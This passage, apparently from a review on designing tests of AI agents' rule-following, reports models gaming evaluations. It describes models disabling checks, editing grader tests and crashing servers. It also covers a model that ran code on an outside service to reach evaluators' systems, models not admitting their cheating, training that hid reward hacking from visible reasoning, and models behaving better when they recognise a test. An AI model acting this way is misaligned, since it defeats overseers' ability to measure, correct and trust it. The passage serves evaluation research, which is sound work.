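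Zhao and colleagues summarise the trade-off with a *Machiavellian Gap*, the absolute difference between the fall in compliance and the fall in task success. An agent gets a gap of 60 if its compliance drops by 60 points while its task success holds steady, or if it keeps every rule while its task success drops by 60 points. Reading the two rates separately is safer because the gap doesn't show which one fell.

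MAC-Bench generates new scenarios for each test, but the rules don't respond to what the agent does, so it is still a fixed-rule test. Its results also can't show whether an agent disregarded a rule or believed that a chief executive could waive it. A patch stating that no executive can waive the rule would help distinguish these cases. If compliance recovered after the patch, the agent had probably misjudged the executive's authority.

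Fixed tests can also understate failures. Jain, Hartmann and Li found in *Adaptive Adversaries* that language-model agents failed far more often when attackers could adapt over many rounds than when only the first attempt counted.

### Models that cheat on evaluations

Models sometimes break the rules of the evaluations themselves. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the US standards institute NIST, reported on a search of CAISI's old test logs. Models had succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark and at least 0.3% from another. On a coding benchmark, they had succeeded by looking up later versions of the code in at least 0.1% of logs and by gaming the grader in at least 0.2%. The true rates may be higher because the search could have missed cases.

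In the cases CAISI describes, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge and searched it for the answer. GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability in a server, but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a software check fail, but disabled the check instead.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Some models edited the tests that would grade their code, which achieved nothing because the scoring system restored the original tests before grading. An evaluator who counted only successful cheating would have concluded that these models followed the rules.

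CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI then patched its instructions for the server task. The new instructions require models to use the specified vulnerability, which the old ones did not, and count a crash by other means as a failure. A model that crashed servers in other ways only because no rule forbade it should now stop. However, the old text also warned that someone would monitor the model's actions, and the published replacement omits this warning. In a simple before-and-after comparison, both the rule and the model's expected chance of detection would therefore change.

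The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempted as well as successful cheating in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026). Every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Testers therefore need a record of the model's actions, because neither its account of them nor its written reasoning is reliable.

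Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives figures from the safety firm Gray Swan, which tested models on 25 scenarios across 11 environments. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A gap that large is good evidence that the models behave differently in those scenarios. But GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate could mean either that it serves the purpose of its tasks or that it expects checks. Varying the checks would help distinguish between these explanations.

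### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

A mistake at Google shows how a visible measure can improve while behaviour gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and was not part of any production model.

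During training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The drop in these terms would have looked like a large improvement to someone monitoring the model's vocabulary. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80.

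In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate. This is evidence that the penalty caused the silence. It doesn't show that the model intended to conceal anything, because training can make words less likely without giving a model a reason to avoid them. In either case, a tester would see the visible measure fall while the hidden one does not.

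### Adapting without further training

A test of a finished model can reveal adaptation only if the model changes its behaviour during an episode. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues studied this kind of adaptation in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), using small neural networks that are much simpler than language models.

The networks played 100 rounds of the *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. They earn 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1.

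Weis and colleagues first trained a network against many simple players with fixed habits. Each player had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The network had to work out from the play which player it faced. After training, it could identify an opponent's habits and switch to the best response within a single game, with no change to its parameters.

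The researchers then froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned *extortion*, which means exploiting an opponent's willingness to adapt to take more than an equal share. Suppose an extorter cooperates 70% of the time after the other player cooperates, and never after the other player defects. A player who always cooperates earns 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 a round, while one who always defects earns nothing after the first round. Cooperation is the best response, even though the extorter earns more, at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 a round. In the experiment, one training method produced an extorter that earned about 1.25 a round.

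When two extorting networks trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With one of the two training methods, cooperation sometimes collapsed later.

If language models can adapt to a regulator without further training, a test can show this adaptation, provided that the episode is long enough and the history stays in the model's context. But the result will describe how a particular agent behaves with a particular regulator. A regulator that has learned how the agent adapts may push it into compliance that disappears under another regulator. If the regulator is also a language model that adapts in context, the agent may instead be able to teach it to inspect less.

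Networks that received their opponent's identity at the start ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues attribute this to the networks never needing to infer whom they faced. A tester who wants to measure inference should therefore not label regulators as strict or lenient in the prompt.

### Agents that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave unusually well because someone will read the results, or unusually badly because its actions have no real consequences. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to sort 746 transcripts into evaluations and ordinary use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of ordinary use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model in each closed family did best.

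A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested when no one asks, or act on that recognition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic, but warns that a model that doesn't mention it may still be aware. There is some evidence that recognition changes behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being evaluated, and more covert actions when researchers removed that reasoning.

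Comparing the frozen and adaptive arms helps only if the agent recognises the test equally often in each. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 10% of attempts when it recognises a test and 40% when it doesn't. If it recognises the frozen arm as a test half the time, its violation rate there is 25%. If the patches make the adaptive arm look more artificial and the agent recognises it 80% of the time, the rate falls to 16%. The patches would seem to have prevented violations even if they closed no loophole. Testers can check for this by asking a separate copy of the model to classify transcripts from each arm as tests or real use.

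One reply is that real agents also know that someone may be watching. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about feedback or oversight beyond the scenario itself, whether in training, testing or deployment. If a model reasons about oversight in deployment as well as in tests, its response to inspections in a test may carry over to real use. Its belief that the harm is only simulated would not carry over, so this reply answers only part of the objection.

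*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that evaluators report a restricted claim instead of a capability score. For an adaptive test, this claim might include the violation rates at inspection rates of 5% and 50%, the update ratio, and how often the model recognised the test in each condition.

### Skill, disposition and motive

A *disposition* is a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Finding an exploit is weak evidence of a disposition to exploit rules if the instructions reward a high score, as they did in SocioHack. A skilled lawyer can find gaps in a law without intending to use them.

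Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes much of the difference between models to training. CAISI's *Background* cites a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. The researchers had made the tasks impossible to solve honestly, so only a model able to find an exploit could score at all, which may explain why their result differs from AISI's.

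A tester can distinguish an agent's skill at finding loopholes from its inclination to use them by asking it to list every loophole it can find, then watching which ones it uses when instructed to respect the rule's purpose. If one agent lists 20 and uses two, while another lists four and uses three, the first is better at finding loopholes and the second is more inclined to use them. This comparison will be unreliable if an agent refuses to list what it has found.

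Any disposition may also belong to the whole agent and not just to its language model, so evaluators shouldn't report a result from one agent setup as a property of the model. In MAC-Bench, GPT-4o's compliance under pressure was 72.1% when it worked alone, alternating between reasoning and action, but 38.5% when a group of agents divided the work. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent in the group attended to its own subtask and none attended to the overall policy.

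Even a reliable pattern of behaviour doesn't show an agent's motive. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found that, during reinforcement learning, a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions. The model might value reward for its own sake or seek it as a means to something else. One participant in the discussion of that post considers the second possibility much more worrying, but says that nobody can currently distinguish the two in a real model. CAISI doesn't have to distinguish them when it judges its own tests, because a solution that the evaluator didn't intend makes the measurement less valid whatever the model's motive.

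### Unrealistic regulators

A badly designed regulator may provoke conduct that would never occur elsewhere. AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible cybersecurity task. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A regulator could have a similar effect if its patches leave no honest way to succeed.

After each patch, testers can confirm that at least one honest plan still works. They can also use update speeds and inspection rates from real agencies, and repeat the test with several regulators. If an agent turns to concealment only under a regulator that rejects nearly every honest plan, testers should limit the finding to that condition. The finding may still matter, because people sometimes give agents impossible tasks by mistake, as AISI did.

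Some artificiality may be unavoidable. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between models recognising a test from its environment and recognising it from the task itself. Better simulated records and delays can reduce the first, but a model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it receives a high-stakes job that nobody currently gives to models. Testing ordinary purchasing or record-keeping avoids this, but provides less evidence about the rare situations where violations would do the most harm.

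### Training that teaches the exploits

A test that trains the agent between rounds may produce the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises two relevant studies. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks it could exploit, and the model went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users in other settings. AISI researchers reproduced the reward hacking with open models in 2026, but the wider misconduct appeared only in some models and runs.

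The Anthropic study found that three measures limited the wider misconduct: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, in which developers state in the training prompt that exploiting the task is acceptable there. Inoculation prompting may make a model less likely to treat an exploit as permission for misconduct elsewhere, but it changes what the test measures, because using the exploit no longer violates the instructions.

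A simpler precaution is to train a copy of the agent, record what it learns and never release the copy. Testers can then examine the original model separately. Developers also need to keep the logs out of later training data, or future models could learn the exploits.

This precaution fails if a developer keeps adjusting the model intended for release until it passes. As in Google's accidental experiment, training may remove the signs of a violation but not the violation. Regulators and hidden measures not used in training provide a better final check. But each time the developer uses their results to choose which version to release, the choice favours versions that happen to do well on those particular checks, so the tester will eventually need new ones.
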